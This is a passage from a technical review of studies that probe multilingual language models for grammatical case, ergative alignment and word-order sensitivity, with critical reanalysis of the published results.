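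| Model | Target (%) | Words before (%) | Words after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 58.9 | 24.3 | 16.7 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 54.4 | 27.0 | 18.6 |
| Character LSTM | 79.0 | 15.7 | 5.3 |

The words before the target contributed more than the words after it in 172 of the 247 tasks. Acs and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the languages themselves, because encoders have no built-in preference for either direction and untrained encoders did not show it. Most of the languages are Indo-European, so the asymmetry may not hold more widely.

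The target was the most informative position in all but 28 tasks, and most of the exceptions have a grammatical explanation. Hindi and Urdu nouns take the "oblique" case only before a postposition, so the word after the noun gets roughly two thirds of the credit for noun case in these languages, compared with an average of about 10 percent. In German, the article before the noun usually shows the case, and it gets more credit than the noun.

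Acs and colleagues credit XLM-RoBERTa with "an impressive sensitivity to grammatical regularities." In Hindi, though, the regularity is that a postposition follows the noun, so a probe could do well by checking whether the next word is a postposition, which is still a surface cue even though it is outside the target word.

Shapley values also can't show whether two sources of information overlap. Suppose a probe gets 80 percent of the way to full accuracy with the target alone and 70 percent with the context alone. The target's Shapley value is the average of its contribution when uncovered first (80) and second (100 − 70 = 30), which is 55. Its value would also be 55 if there were no overlap, with the target alone giving 55 and the context alone 45.

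The real data look more like the overlapping case. Probes score 80.0 percent on mBERT's embedding layer, before any information from other words has reached the target, and 75.8 percent when the target is hidden. These scores cover about 79 and 70 percent of the gap between the 41 percent baseline and mBERT's full score of 90.4 percent. So the ending and the context probably indicate the same tag in most sentences, and a probe that has both could be relying on either.

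### When one form has several values

Syncretism helps here because it removes information from the ending. Turk and Neu illustrate this with the Russian word for "party." The form *večerinok* is always genitive plural, but *večerinki* can be genitive singular or nominative plural.

| Russian | Word for word | Number the form allows | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *komnata dlja večerinok* | room for party-GENITIVE.PLURAL | plural | the noun's ending |
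| *komnata dlja večerinki* | room for party-GENITIVE.SINGULAR | either | *dlja* "for," which requires the genitive |
| *večerinki byli* | party-NOMINATIVE.PLURAL were | either | the plural verb |

A probe that relies on the noun's ending gets the first example right and has to guess on the other two. If it gets all three right, it must have used context. But it could still be using a surface cue, if it has learned that *večerinki* is singular after *dlja*. Ruling this out requires phrases whose neighboring words are also ambiguous. The German *die Demonstrationen*, "the demonstrations," has the same article and noun form as a subject and as an object, so only the rest of the clause shows its role. Such nouns are more useful in probes for subjects and objects than in a general test of morphology.

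Acs and colleagues deliberately kept ambiguous words, which earlier studies had filtered out, but they do not report accuracy on them separately. Only 6.5 percent of the words in the source corpora had more than one analysis. A probe that was always right on unambiguous words and chose between two tags at random on the rest would average almost 97 percent, well above both models. High average accuracy is therefore not evidence that the models resolve syncretism. If ambiguous words are as common in the test sentences as in the corpora, each task has only about 13 ambiguous targets, but all the tasks together have over 3,000, which would be enough for a separate analysis.

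German noun case comes closest to a test. *Unsupervised Disambiguation of Syncretism in Inflected Lexicons* (2018) points out that no German noun distinguishes the nominative, accusative and genitive in the plural. *Wörter* ("words"), for example, is the same in all three. XLM-RoBERTa scored 80.7 percent on German noun case and mBERT 72.9 percent, both far below their averages for noun case. The models must be using context, mainly the article, but imperfectly.

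The Slavic results are harder to interpret. The models' advantage over the character LSTM was particularly large for Slavic case and gender, which Acs and colleagues attribute to complicated endings and frequent syncretism. The complicated endings alone might explain this, since 2,000 examples are few for learning six to eight cases in three genders.

An earlier study, *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2021), does separate visible from hidden marking, using the Hebrew definite article. After some prepositions the article is written, as in *miha-*, "from the." After others it only changes a vowel that Hebrew does not write, so *le-* "to a" and *la-* "to the" look identical. A linear probe on mBERT found 56 percent of the written articles and 40 percent of the unwritten ones, and its reports of unwritten articles were also wrong more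 often.

Hebrew repeats the article on adjectives: "the small house" is *habayit hakatan*, literally "the-house the-small." This helped the probe, which found about 53 percent of unwritten articles when the noun had an adjective and about 33 percent when it did not, based on the shares that Shapiro and colleagues report. They suggest that mBERT has learned that nouns and adjectives agree. The numbers fit that explanation, but in many of the sentences where the probe succeeded, the article was written on the next word.

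The *večerinki* examples come from research on agreement errors. People are more likely to accept "the room for the party were" when "party" is the singular *večerinki*, which looks like a nominative plural, than when it is the true plural *večerinok*. Turk and Neu looked for the same effect in a small Russian GPT-style model by measuring surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives a word. The surprisal of the wrong verb differed by only 0.04 between the two forms, with a standard error of 0.28. They suggest that the model relies more than people do on the surrounding syntax, which rules out the misleading reading. Two effects may also have canceled out, with *večerinok* attracting a plural verb by its meaning and *večerinki* by its form.

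### Shared trees and shared neurons

Acs and colleagues trained a separate probe for every task, so their results can't show whether the models use a shared representation across languages. Two other studies of the same generation of models addressed this question more directly.

Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, asked whether mBERT represents which words belong together in the same way across languages. Linguists draw a sentence as a tree in which each word is linked to the word it depends on. Chi and colleagues looked for a matrix *B* that projects activations into a smaller subspace where the squared distance between two words, ‖*B*(*h*<sub>*i*</sub> − *h*<sub>*j*</sub>)‖², matches the number of links between them in the tree. Averaged over 11 languages, a probe trained on the language itself recovered 76.8 percent of the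 links. A probe trained on the ten other languages recovered 70.4 percent, and a probe on a mostly untrained mBERT recovered 52.9 percent. Transfer to Chinese was poor. The probe trained on the other languages recovered 51.3 percent of the links, compared with 66.3 percent for the probe trained on Chinese.

They also tested whether the subspace depends on word order. French puts some adjectives before the noun and others after it. Probes trained on languages that nearly always put the adjective first recovered 84.3 percent of the links for French adjectives before the noun and 86.2 percent for those after it. This rules out a fixed order as the explanation, but the probes could still be linking any adjective to an adjacent noun, because the score ignores the direction of the link.

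The probe learned only distances, without labels such as "subject" or "object." But when Chi and colleagues plotted the differences between linked words, English and French relations of the same type tended to cluster. Mysiak and Cyranka (2023) later found in *Is German secretly a Slavic language?* that the five best training languages for any Slavic language were always Slavic. This pattern did not appear with an untrained network.

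*Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models encode a grammatical category, such as number, in the same neurons for each language. For 43 languages and 14 categories, it identified the 50 neurons in a model's last layer that were most informative about the category, then compared these lists between languages. On average, about 10 of the 50 neurons matched. Two random lists would share about three if the layer had 768 neurons, as in mBERT.

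Number was shared much more widely than case. In the smaller version of XLM-RoBERTa, 51 percent of language pairs had a statistically significant overlap for number and 18 percent did for case. This may be partly because number usually has two values, while case systems range from a few to more than a dozen. Overlap was also greater between related languages and for languages with more training text.

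The overlap between two languages' most informative neurons, whether high or low, doesn't show whether the model encodes a category the same way in both. A neuron could be informative about number in both languages but activate more for plurals in one and less in the other. And if a model spreads a category across hundreds of neurons, two short lists of the most informative ones may differ even though a probe trained on one language would work well on the other.

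### Repetitions on larger models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) repeated the basic measurement on 25 models, from BERT to decoders with up to 8 billion parameters, in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. Linear probes identified a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, with over 90 percent accuracy at most layers in every language except Turkish, where it was about 80 to 90 percent. A word's dictionary form became harder to recover in later layers, and in Turkish accuracy fell from 95 to 25 percent.

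Selectivity for inflection was between 0.4 and 0.6, which does not rule out that the probes relied on word endings. Li and Subramani did not test this by hiding or shuffling words, and they left forms with several functions for later work. Inflection is still easy to decode in newer models, but it is unclear how much of that information comes from context.

Ambiguous forms can still lead to errors in large models' output. *Prompt and circumstance* (2025) prompted a language model to label the parts of words in Tsez, a language of the Caucasus. The model made the most errors on forms with two functions, above all a verb ending that marks either a past event the speaker did not witness or a linked clause, as in "after she got up." Tsez is a low-resource language, so the model may have seen too little of it to learn the difference. Other researchers have searched for shared grammatical features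 in large models using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features, and have tested the features they found by using them to steer the output.

In a decoder, the activation at a word reflects only the text up to that point, so a probe at a Hindi noun has no access to the postposition that follows. Acs and colleagues found most of the information about Hindi case in that postposition. To repeat their test on a current decoder, a researcher would have to probe a later token. A low score at the noun would not mean that the model had failed to identify the case.

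## Subjects in ergative and nominative languages

Researchers usually test a probe on the categories they trained it on. Papadimitriou and colleagues instead trained probes on mBERT only to tell transitive subjects (A) from objects (O), then tested them on intransitive subjects (S).

In "The dog slept," such a probe has to label "dog," which is an S, as either A or O, and its training doesn't determine which. English groups S with A, while Basque usually groups it with O. A and O mean the same thing in both languages, so the training labels don't reflect this difference. If the probes classify S differently in Basque and English, the difference must come from mBERT's activations for the nouns.

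### Classifying an unseen category

The sentences came from Universal Dependencies corpora in 24 languages. For each language, Papadimitriou and colleagues collected 1,012 A nouns and 1,012 O nouns, so guessing would score 50 percent. They excluded passive clauses and pronouns, and counted indirect objects as O. They trained separate two-layer probes on mBERT's input embeddings and on the output of each of its 12 layers.

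In layers 7 to 10, the probes distinguished A from O with over 90 percent accuracy in most languages. They usually labeled S as A, but did so less often in Basque, Hindi and Urdu, the languages with ergative marking. Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that alignment, a property of a whole language that no single transitive sentence shows, affects how mBERT represents nouns.

The results within each language are not enough to support this, because a probe that detected only case markers would produce much the same pattern. The forms below come from Comrie, except for the Basque ones.

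| Language | A | O | S | Likely label for S from markers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvian | *bērn-s* "child" | *sun-i* "dog" | *putn-s* "bird" | A |
| Basque | *-k* or *-ek* | no ending | usually no ending | O |
| Hindi, perfective | *ne* after the noun | *ko* or nothing | nothing | O |
| Hindi, imperfective | nothing | *ko* or nothing | nothing | A |

The perfective presents an event as complete ("the boy saw the girl"), and the imperfective covers habitual and ongoing events. In Hindi training data that includes both, nouns without a marker are sometimes A and sometimes O, so a probe trained on that data should give S an intermediate score. English nouns have no case endings, and S normally comes before the verb, as A does, so a probe that relied on position would label S as A.

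"Ergative" is also only a loose description of Hindi under Comrie's classification. Hindi marks A, S and O in three different ways in the perfective, at least when the object is a definite person, and has nominative alignment in the imperfective. In Basque, some intransitive verbs have subjects with the ergative ending, which gives researchers a simple way to check what a probe has learned. A probe that relies on endings would label these subjects A and unmarked intransitive subjects O, while a probe that had learned a general rule grouping S with O would treat both alike.

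Noun endings explain most of the result in Singh's *Probing Multilingual BERT for Ergative-Absolutive Alignments in Basque*. Singh trained linear probes on mBERT to distinguish ergative nouns from absolutive ones, absolutive being the unmarked case of O and most S. At layer 9, the probe was 95.0 percent accurate and labeled only 3.7 percent of intransitive subjects as ergative. Singh takes this as evidence that mBERT has acquired the deep structure of ergativity. However, the training labels followed case, so they already put S in the same class as O. The probe on mBERT's input embeddings, which contain no information from other words, was also 87.8 percent accurate and labeled 8.1 percent of intransitive subjects as ergative.

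Basque plurals would make a harder test because the ending *-ak* marks both the ergative singular and the absolutive plural. *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Kryvosheieva and Levy, 2024) gives the example *Saltzaileak tomateak prestatu zituen*, "The salesman prepared the tomatoes," in which A (*saltzaileak*) and O (*tomateak*) have the same ending. A probe that relies on endings should rate plural intransitive subjects as more A-like than singular ones. If a probe rated them the same, endings could not explain its answers. Singh describes an error of this kind, in which the absolutive plural *instituzioak* "the institutions" was labeled as ergative.

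### Applying a Basque probe to other languages

Transfer between languages is better evidence. English has no ergative ending, so if a probe trained on Basque still tends to group English intransitive subjects with objects, it must have learned something other than that ending from Basque.

Papadimitriou and colleagues tested each probe on the other languages without retraining. At layer 10, the probes averaged 82.6 percent accuracy on A and O. Probes trained on an ergative language were less likely to label S as A in other languages. The estimated effect was about 11 percentage points (β = .11, t = 2.63), which implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 19 points.

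This is the study's best evidence that alignment affects mBERT's representations of nouns. A difference in animacy between Basque and English subjects can't easily explain it, since the same English nouns can be classified by both a probe trained on Basque and one trained on, say, Spanish. But the effect was found with only three training languages, and two of them, Hindi and Urdu, are nearly identical. Testing these probes on more nouns or languages would not show whether a probe trained on another ergative language, such as an Australian one, would behave the same way.

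A lower score for S also doesn't necessarily mean that S has moved closer to O. A probe trained on Basque may learn to use signs of ergative case to identify A nouns. If those signs are weaker in English, the probe may label fewer nouns of every kind as A. The invented numbers below show how this could produce an 11-point effect.

| Training language | Probability of the A label for A (%) | For S (%) | For O (%) |
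|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Ergative | 80 | 69 | 5 |

The score for S is 11 points lower with the ergative training language than with the nominative one, but the score for A is also 10 points lower. The position of S between O and A hardly changes, from 88 percent of the way to A with the nominative language to 85 percent with the ergative one. To rule out the possibility that S drops only because A does, a researcher would have to measure S relative to both A and O in the same test language.

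Finnish and Estonian have nominative alignment, but their probes also labeled S as A less often than the probes for most other languages. One possible reason is the partitive case, which Finnish uses for many objects and for some intransitive subjects. The word *lapsia* "children" has the same form in *Näin lapsia*, "I saw children," and *Pihalla leikkii lapsia*, "There are children playing in the yard." If this is the reason, the probes are sensitive to which subjects and objects share a form, and the division of languages into ergative and nominative is too coarse to predict the probes' behavior. It would also make the surface explanation of the Basque result more plausible.

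A classifier may not need any grammar to reach the average transfer score of 82.6 percent. The classifier that Mahowald and colleagues trained on word vectors, without word order, averaged 82 percent in languages without case marking and 89 percent in languages with it. Their task was different, because their classifier chose between two nouns and also had the verb, and they trained it on the language they tested it on. Still, the scores are similar, so high transfer accuracy alone can't show that mBERT represents subjects by their grammatical role.

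### Animacy, case and passives

Papadimitriou and colleagues found that, among nouns with the same role, case changed the probability of the A label by about 15 points, nearly as much as animacy did (16 points). A probe that responded only to role would show neither effect.

Passive subjects, which were left out of the probe's training data, received intermediate scores. In "The bone was chewed by the dog," the bone is the grammatical subject, but it undergoes the action as an object usually does. The intermediate scores could arise because mBERT represents both facts, or because the probe combines weak cues. The bone comes first, like most A nouns, but is inanimate, like most O nouns. Passives with an animate subject, such as "The traveler was baffled by the map," would help separate these explanations.

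How much the animacy effect matters depends on how subjects are defined. Papadimitriou and colleagues draw on functional linguistics, in which subjecthood is a matter of degree and a typical subject is a living thing that acts on something and that the text is about. On this view, animacy is part of subjecthood, and a model that represents subjects this way has learned something true about language. But a probe meant to identify who did what to whom is still wrong if it labels "traveler" as the subject of "The map baffled the traveler."

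The probe may also be responsible for some of the animacy effect. If most A nouns in the training sentences refer to living things and most O nouns do not, the probe will learn to use whatever animacy information is available, even if mBERT stores role separately. Counterexamples are rare in ordinary text. In the English sample of Mahowald and colleagues, only about 5 percent of clauses had an inanimate subject and an animate object. Training the probe on equal numbers of animate and inanimate nouns in each role would remove the correlation, and testing it on English sentences with the two nouns swapped can show whether its predictions still follow role.

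Animacy could also make S look like O within a language, because intransitive subjects include both people ("the child slept") and things ("the door opened"). Du Bois proposed in 1987 that speakers of all languages introduce new people and things with full nouns as S or O, and mostly use pronouns, or nothing, for A. S and O would then resemble each other in everyday speech even in a nominative language. Haig and Schnell (2016), in *The discourse basis of ergativity revisited*, checked 19 collections of speech from 15 languages and found little evidence that S and O pattern together outside the Mayan language Du Bois had studied. They confirmed that A is seldom a full noun, and argued that whether A refers to a human explains this better than whether it refers to something new.

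However, Egurtzegi, Blasi and colleagues found that Basque speakers do distribute full nouns in an ergative way, and that both animacy and grammatical role drive this (*Discourse ergativity and human reference in Basque (Studies in Language)*, University of Zurich, 2025). This matters for the probes because Papadimitriou and colleagues excluded pronouns. If the full nouns used as intransitive subjects are less often animate in Basque than in other languages, a probe that relied on animacy would label more of them O. The result would look like ergative alignment even if the probe ignored case endings. Comparing only animate intransitive subjects across languages would show how much of the difference remains.

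### Georgian, where the subject's case depends on the verb

Georgian allows a comparison without differences in vocabulary or amount of training text, because its case marking changes within the language, depending on the verb's tense and aspect. Gallagher and Heyer (2026), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment*, give these examples:

- **Present:** *Mama sakhl-s ashenebs*, "father.NOMINATIVE house-DATIVE builds": "Father builds a house."
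- **Past:** *Mama-m sakhl-i aashena*, "father-ERGATIVE house-NOMINATIVE built": "Father built a house."
- **Perfect:** *Mama-s sakhl-i aushenebia*, "father-DATIVE house-NOMINATIVE has.built": "Father has built a house," with the implication that there is evidence of it.

The father is animate, comes first and does the building in all three sentences, but his case changes each time. The ending *-s* marks the object in the present and the subject in the perfect. A probe that had learned from present-tense sentences that nouns in *-s* are objects would label the father as the object in the perfect. If it labeled the house as the object instead, neither the ending nor a difference between languages could explain its success. Position and animacy still could, so a full test would also need object-first sentences and inanimate subjects.

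Gallagher and Heyer tested the models' predictions rather than their activations. They built 370 tests from a Georgian corpus of 3,013 annotated sentences, adding some ergative forms with the help of a native speaker. Each test compares the nominative, ergative and dative forms of one noun, and a model passes if it gives the correct form the highest probability. Random guessing would score 33 percent. Six sets of 50 tests cover the subject and object in each of the three constructions, and a seventh set of 70 covers nominative subjects of intransitive verbs.

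The seven models were small, with 110 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The five encoders were mBERT, RemBERT, two sizes of XLM-RoBERTa, and HPLT-BERT-ka, a model trained only on Georgian. The table gives the encoders' average accuracy when scored on the probability of the noun alone.

| Construction | Subject | Accuracy (%) | Object | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | nominative | 90.8 | dative | 48.0 |
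| Past | ergative | 24.4 | nominative | 88.8 |
| Perfect | dative | 49.6 | nominative | 89.6 |

Accuracy depended almost entirely on which case was correct. Across all seven sets, it averaged 88.6 percent for the nominative, 48.8 percent for the dative and 24.4 percent for the ergative. Whether the noun was a subject or an object made little difference.

The nominative score is weak evidence of learning, because a model that always preferred the nominative would get every nominative test right and every other test wrong. The errors suggest a bias toward the nominative, which the models chose in 83.2 percent of their failures on datives and 74.4 percent of their failures on ergatives. The models were still somewhat sensitive to context, since the correct case had the highest average probability in every set, including the ergative one. However, a few confident answers can raise an average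 without changing many individual choices. A better test of whether a model has learned the rule would measure how much the probability of a noun's ergative form rises when the verb changes from present to past.

Gallagher and Heyer attribute the poor ergative scores mainly to how rare the case is. Their corpus has 11,438 nominatives, 10,034 datives and only 475 ergatives. This explanation is plausible for the ergative. Ergative alignment itself does not seem too hard for a language model, since GPT-2 models learned it in Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld's artificial languages. But the models scored 40 points lower on the dative than on the nominative, although the two cases are almost equally common. The corpus counts include every use of a case, so perhaps only a small share of the datives are subjects or direct objects.

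mGPT-ka, a 1.3-billion-parameter decoder adapted to Georgian, did much better than the other six models. It chose the correct ergative subject 84 percent of the time and the correct dative subject 78 percent of the time. Georgian verbs often come last, and a decoder has no access to the verb when it predicts an earlier noun, so Gallagher and Heyer scored the probability of the whole sentence for this model. The scoring method doesn't explain its lead, because the other six models chose the correct ergative subject only 14 to 26 percent of the time when scored the same way.

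mGPT-ka must have learned that certain noun endings go with certain verb forms. It may not have needed to know which noun was the subject, however. In the past-tense tests, the object already has its nominative ending, and the model only has to recognize that a nominative, an ergative and a past-tense verb make a familiar combination. With 50 tests per set, 84 percent is 42 correct answers, too few to divide reliably by word order or animacy. The sentences may also have been in the models' training data.

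The three constructions use different sentences, so the comparison between cases is less controlled than the examples about the father suggest. Writing each sentence in all three constructions would keep the nouns the same. The benchmark also leaves out ergative intransitive subjects, which would be the most useful for testing alignment. Gallagher and Heyer describe the intransitive subject as nominative in the past tense, but Comrie quotes *Nino-m daamtknara*, "Nino yawned," in which Nino has the ergative ending, and contrasts it with "Vakhtang was a doctor," in which Vakhtang does not. All 70 intransitive tests have nominative subjects, so a model could pass them without distinguishing between these two kinds of subject.

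### Larger models

No published study appears to have repeated the full test, training a probe on A and O and then using it to classify S, on a current large language model. Most of these models are decoders, whose activations at "dog" are identical in "The dog slept" and "The dog chased the cat." A probe at that word would therefore have to give S the same label as A, whatever the model had learned about subjects. As with Hindi case, the researcher would need to probe a later word and check that the probe was detecting the noun's role, not just whether the verb was transitive.

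Kryvosheieva and Levy ran the closest test on larger models, using Hindi sentences to examine 18 models, the largest with 176 billion parameters. In Hindi, a transitive subject has *ne* after it if the verb is perfective and not otherwise. The two sentences in each test pair begin the same way, with or without *ne*, but one has a perfective verb and the other a habitual verb. "The bull eats their carrot," for example, has no *ne* and needs the habitual *khātā*, not the perfective *khāyā*. Across six sets of 1,000 pairs, the models chose the correct verb 87.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

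Making the object longer, from "carrot" to "their friend's carrot," did not lower accuracy, so the models were not relying only on adjacent words. But they could still have predicted a perfective verb whenever *ne* had appeared, which requires no representation of A, S or O. Sentences with two clauses, in which *ne* belongs to the subject of the verb not being predicted, would be a better test.

Only mBERT failed. It preferred the habitual verb even after *ne* and scored significantly below chance on all three sets that required the perfective. It also had the lowest score on Georgian ergative subjects, 8 percent when measured on the noun alone. Papadimitriou and colleagues found signs of ergative alignment in this same model. The findings are compatible because a probe can detect *ne* or an ergative ending in mBERT's activations even if mBERT makes little use of it when predicting words.

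## Subject and object when word order is fixed, free or scrambled

In most English clauses, such as "The chef chopped the onion," word order and word meaning indicate the same subject, so a probe could be using either. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) tests probes on clauses where the two cues disagree, such as "The onion chopped the chef."

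### Nouns in unexpected roles

They trained small probes to tell transitive subjects from objects on 864 nouns of each kind from ordinary English sentences. Each layer of BERT and GPT-2 had its own probe, and one more probe used only the noun's static embedding, which contains no information about context.

Papadimitriou and colleagues used this static probe to define each noun's expected role. They classed a noun as a prototypical subject if the probe gave it a probability above 50 percent of being a subject, and as a prototypical object otherwise. "Chef" would probably be a prototypical subject and "onion" a prototypical object, so both would have non-prototypical roles in "The onion chopped the chef."

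The probes were accurate at every layer for nouns in prototypical roles. For nouns in non-prototypical roles, early layers mostly reflected the word's usual role, and the probes became accurate only after the middle layers. This difference was not visible in average accuracy because prototypical roles are so common, as the invented numbers below illustrate.

| | Prototypical, 85% of nouns (%) | Non-prototypical, 15% of nouns (%) | Average (%) |
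|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 95 | 20 | 84 |
| Late layer | 95 | 85 | 94 |

The early layer's 84 percent looks like decent evidence of grammar, but a probe that always chose each noun's usual role would score 85.

Non-prototypical nouns are defined as the ones the static probe gets wrong, so its accuracy on them is necessarily zero. Some of its errors are near misses, such as a subject given a 49 percent probability of being a subject, and a newly trained probe would correct a few of these by luck. A small improvement just after the static embeddings would therefore not be evidence of grammar. Luck is a less plausible explanation for an improvement that continues through the middle layers.

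In a second experiment, Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped the subject and object instead of sorting the nouns. They used clauses from a corpus in which both were full nouns and either both singular or both plural. "A girl raises her hand" became "A hand raises her girl." Both versions contain the same words, so neither the meaning of "girl" nor the other words in the sentence can explain why a probe would label it differently in each. In the higher layers, the probes classified the nouns in both versions with high accuracy.

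Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, object that such results might still depend on animacy or word frequency. This seems unlikely for the swapped pairs, since "girl" is equally animate and equally frequent in both versions. Their own experiment tests whether models use roles to predict words. It includes 120 pairs in which both participants are people, such as "which customer the waitress served" and "which waitress the customer served." A model that uses roles should give "served" a lower probability in the second. GPT-2 small showed no such difference, and larger versions of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa were less sensitive to this swap than to replacing one of the nouns with a less suitable one. But to pass this test, a model must both identify the subject and have learned that waitresses usually serve customers.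 A low score doesn't show which of these the model failed to do, or whether it did both but didn't combine them.

Swapping the nouns also changes their positions, so the probes might have learned only that subjects come early. To check, Papadimitriou and colleagues shuffled the words so that none moved more than two places, which roughly preserves a noun's position in a long sentence. They then trained and tested new probes on the shuffled sentences. These probes still did well on prototypical nouns but were close to chance on non-prototypical ones, so a noun's rough position is not enough to reveal its role.

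A noun's position relative to the verb might be enough, though, and the shuffling destroys that too. Moving each word by at most two places can turn "The chef chopped the onion" into "The the onion chef chopped," where both nouns come before the verb and the onion comes first. A probe that relied on the rule "subjects come before the verb" would fail on this sentence, and so would a probe for grammatical role. Relative clauses could help distinguish the two probes, because both nouns come before the verb in "the onion that the chef chopped." Simple active clauses in English offer no such contrast.

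### Two word orders in Greek

Greek marks case on articles and many nouns, so a subject can come before or after its verb without changing who did what. Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026), in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, used this freedom to follow word order through the layers of a large language model. Here is one of their sentence pairs:

- **Subject before verb:** *O daskalos pou i mathitria sympathei fevgei*, "the teacher that the student likes leaves."
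- **Verb before subject:** *O daskalos pou sympathei i mathitria fevgei*, "the teacher that likes the student leaves."

Both mean "The teacher that the student likes is leaving." The article *i* is nominative, so the student is the one who likes the teacher. With the accusative *ti mathitria*, the verb-first version would mean "The teacher who likes the student is leaving." Zacharopoulos and colleagues call the two orders SVO and VSO, although the object of "likes" is the teacher, who comes first in both.

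A template generated 128 such sentences for the main experiment and 1,024 for a larger one. The main model was Llama-Krikri-8B, a Greek and English model built on Llama 3.1. For each sentence and layer, Zacharopoulos and colleagues took the activations of every token after *pou* ("that") and reduced them to their mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided their distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). A linear probe then predicted the sentence's word order from these four numbers. The probe did not have to identify the subject or object, which are the same in both versions, and the word order it detects is itself a surface cue.

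Probes could decode word order from the early layers on, most clearly in the middle layers and hardly at all in the last few. Probes trained on a single layer between roughly 5 and 19 also worked on many other layers in that range. A per-layer accuracy curve can't show whether the late layers lose the information or store it in another format, so a single probe was then trained on layers 20 to 31 and tested on each earlier layer. On a run of early layers its AUROC was below 0.5, so it tended to rank the sentences backwards. The table gives its answers on those layers.

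| Actual order | Probe answers "SVO" (%) | Probe answers "VSO" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SVO | 98.0 | 2.0 |
| VSO | 99.3 | 0.7 |

Zacharopoulos and colleagues emphasize the 99.3 percent and conclude that late layers recode sentences toward the language's canonical, or neutral, word order. But the probe gave the same answer to nearly every sentence, whatever its order, and its overall accuracy was 49.3 percent. This could happen if the four numbers are generally higher or lower in late layers than in early ones, which would put all the early-layer sentences on the same side of the probe's boundary.

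The AUROC is better evidence, since it depends on how the probe ranks sentences and not on where its boundary lies. A value below 0.5 suggests that the relation between the four numbers and word order reverses between layers, and the weights of probes trained on single layers do change sign around layer 22. But a reversal affects both orders equally. If SVO sentences have higher variance than VSO sentences in the middle layers and lower variance in the late ones, the VSO sentences haven't become more like SVO sentences. A more direct test would measure whether the activations for a VSO sentence move toward those of its SVO partner in the late layers.

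Even if they do, this design can't show why. Its SVO sentences are all canonical and its VSO sentences are all non-canonical, so the late layers could be favoring the neutral order, the more frequent sequence of words, or subjects before verbs. Repeating the test in a language whose neutral order puts the verb first would separate canonical order from SVO. Zacharopoulos and colleagues acknowledge this confound and that establishing recoding conclusively would require intervening on the late layers.

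### Scrambled sentences

If case endings can identify the subject in any order, a model might cope better with scrambled sentences in a language that has them. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, Feldman, Barak and Peng tested this with mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. They hid one noun, verb, adjective or adverb in each of about 300 sentences per language and counted how often the model restored it exactly. They then changed the rest of the sentence in several ways. Their illustration is "the scientist analyzed the books yesterday," with "analyzed" hidden:

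- **All words shuffled:** "yesterday the the scientist books [hidden]."
- **Content words shuffled:** "the books scientist the yesterday [hidden]," where each "the" keeps its place.
- **Heads swapped:** each word trades places with one that depends on it, such as a verb with its object.
- **Dictionary forms:** "the scientist [hidden] the book yesterday," where the correct answer becomes "analyze."

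The table gives XLM-RoBERTa's accuracy in percent.

| Language | Original | All words shuffled | Content words shuffled | Heads swapped | Dictionary forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.3 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 7.9 | 21.8 |
| German | 33.8 | 1.3 | 19.5 | 16.8 | 15.0 |
| Spanish | 33.8 | 1.3 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 18.1 |
| Russian | 29.3 | 1.3 | 14.7 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| Chinese | 32.5 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 33.3 |

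To compare languages with different starting points, Feldman and colleagues calculated the share of the original accuracy that each change removes:

sensitivity = (original accuracy − accuracy after the change) / original accuracy.

Sensitivity to full shuffling is 0.96 for Russian, almost the same as the 0.98 for English. In mBERT, Russian accuracy fell from 27.6 to 0.8 percent, a sensitivity of 0.97. Even when a word counted as restored if it was among the model's five best guesses, no language exceeded 7 percent after full shuffling. Feldman and colleagues conclude that word order is the dominant cue and that rich case marking does not make up for losing it.

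That conclusion holds for restoring words, but it is only weak evidence about whether a model can tell subjects from objects. A model may correctly represent the scientist as the subject and the books as the object and still predict "read" instead of "analyzed." Or it could predict "analyzed" from "scientist" alone. Full shuffling also separates adjectives from their nouns and prepositions from their phrases. Russian speakers can reorder the subject, verb and object, but they can't put words in any order, so a fully shuffled Russian sentence is as ungrammatical as an English one. A test of role would move whole phrases into orders that Russian allows, then check whether the model can still identify the subject.

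The changes also differ in strength between languages. Swapping heads lowered accuracy less in German than in English, which Feldman and colleagues link to German endings and function words. But the swap also moved fewer words in German (34 percent) than in English (46 percent) or Russian (57 percent). Replacing words with their dictionary forms changed 56 percent of the words in Russian and under 1 percent in Chinese, so it is not surprising that accuracy did not fall in Chinese.

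When Feldman and colleagues combined full shuffling with dictionary forms, accuracy fell by less than the sum of the two separate losses. They warn against reading much into this result, which might suggest that word order and endings carry overlapping information. In Russian, XLM-RoBERTa's original accuracy was 29.3 percent, and it lost 28.0 points from shuffling alone and 16.7 from dictionary forms alone. Subtracting both losses would give −15.4 percent, and accuracy cannot fall below zero, so the combined loss had to be smaller than their sum.

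In Turkish, scores were near zero even on intact sentences. The test left out words of more than six tokens, so only 108 words remained for mBERT and 152 for XLM-RoBERTa. With so few correct answers, the sensitivity measure depends mostly on chance. For example, a model that restores 3 words in the original sentences and 1 in the shuffled ones has a sensitivity of 0.67, from a difference of only two words. In some conditions, scrambling appeared to improve accuracy.

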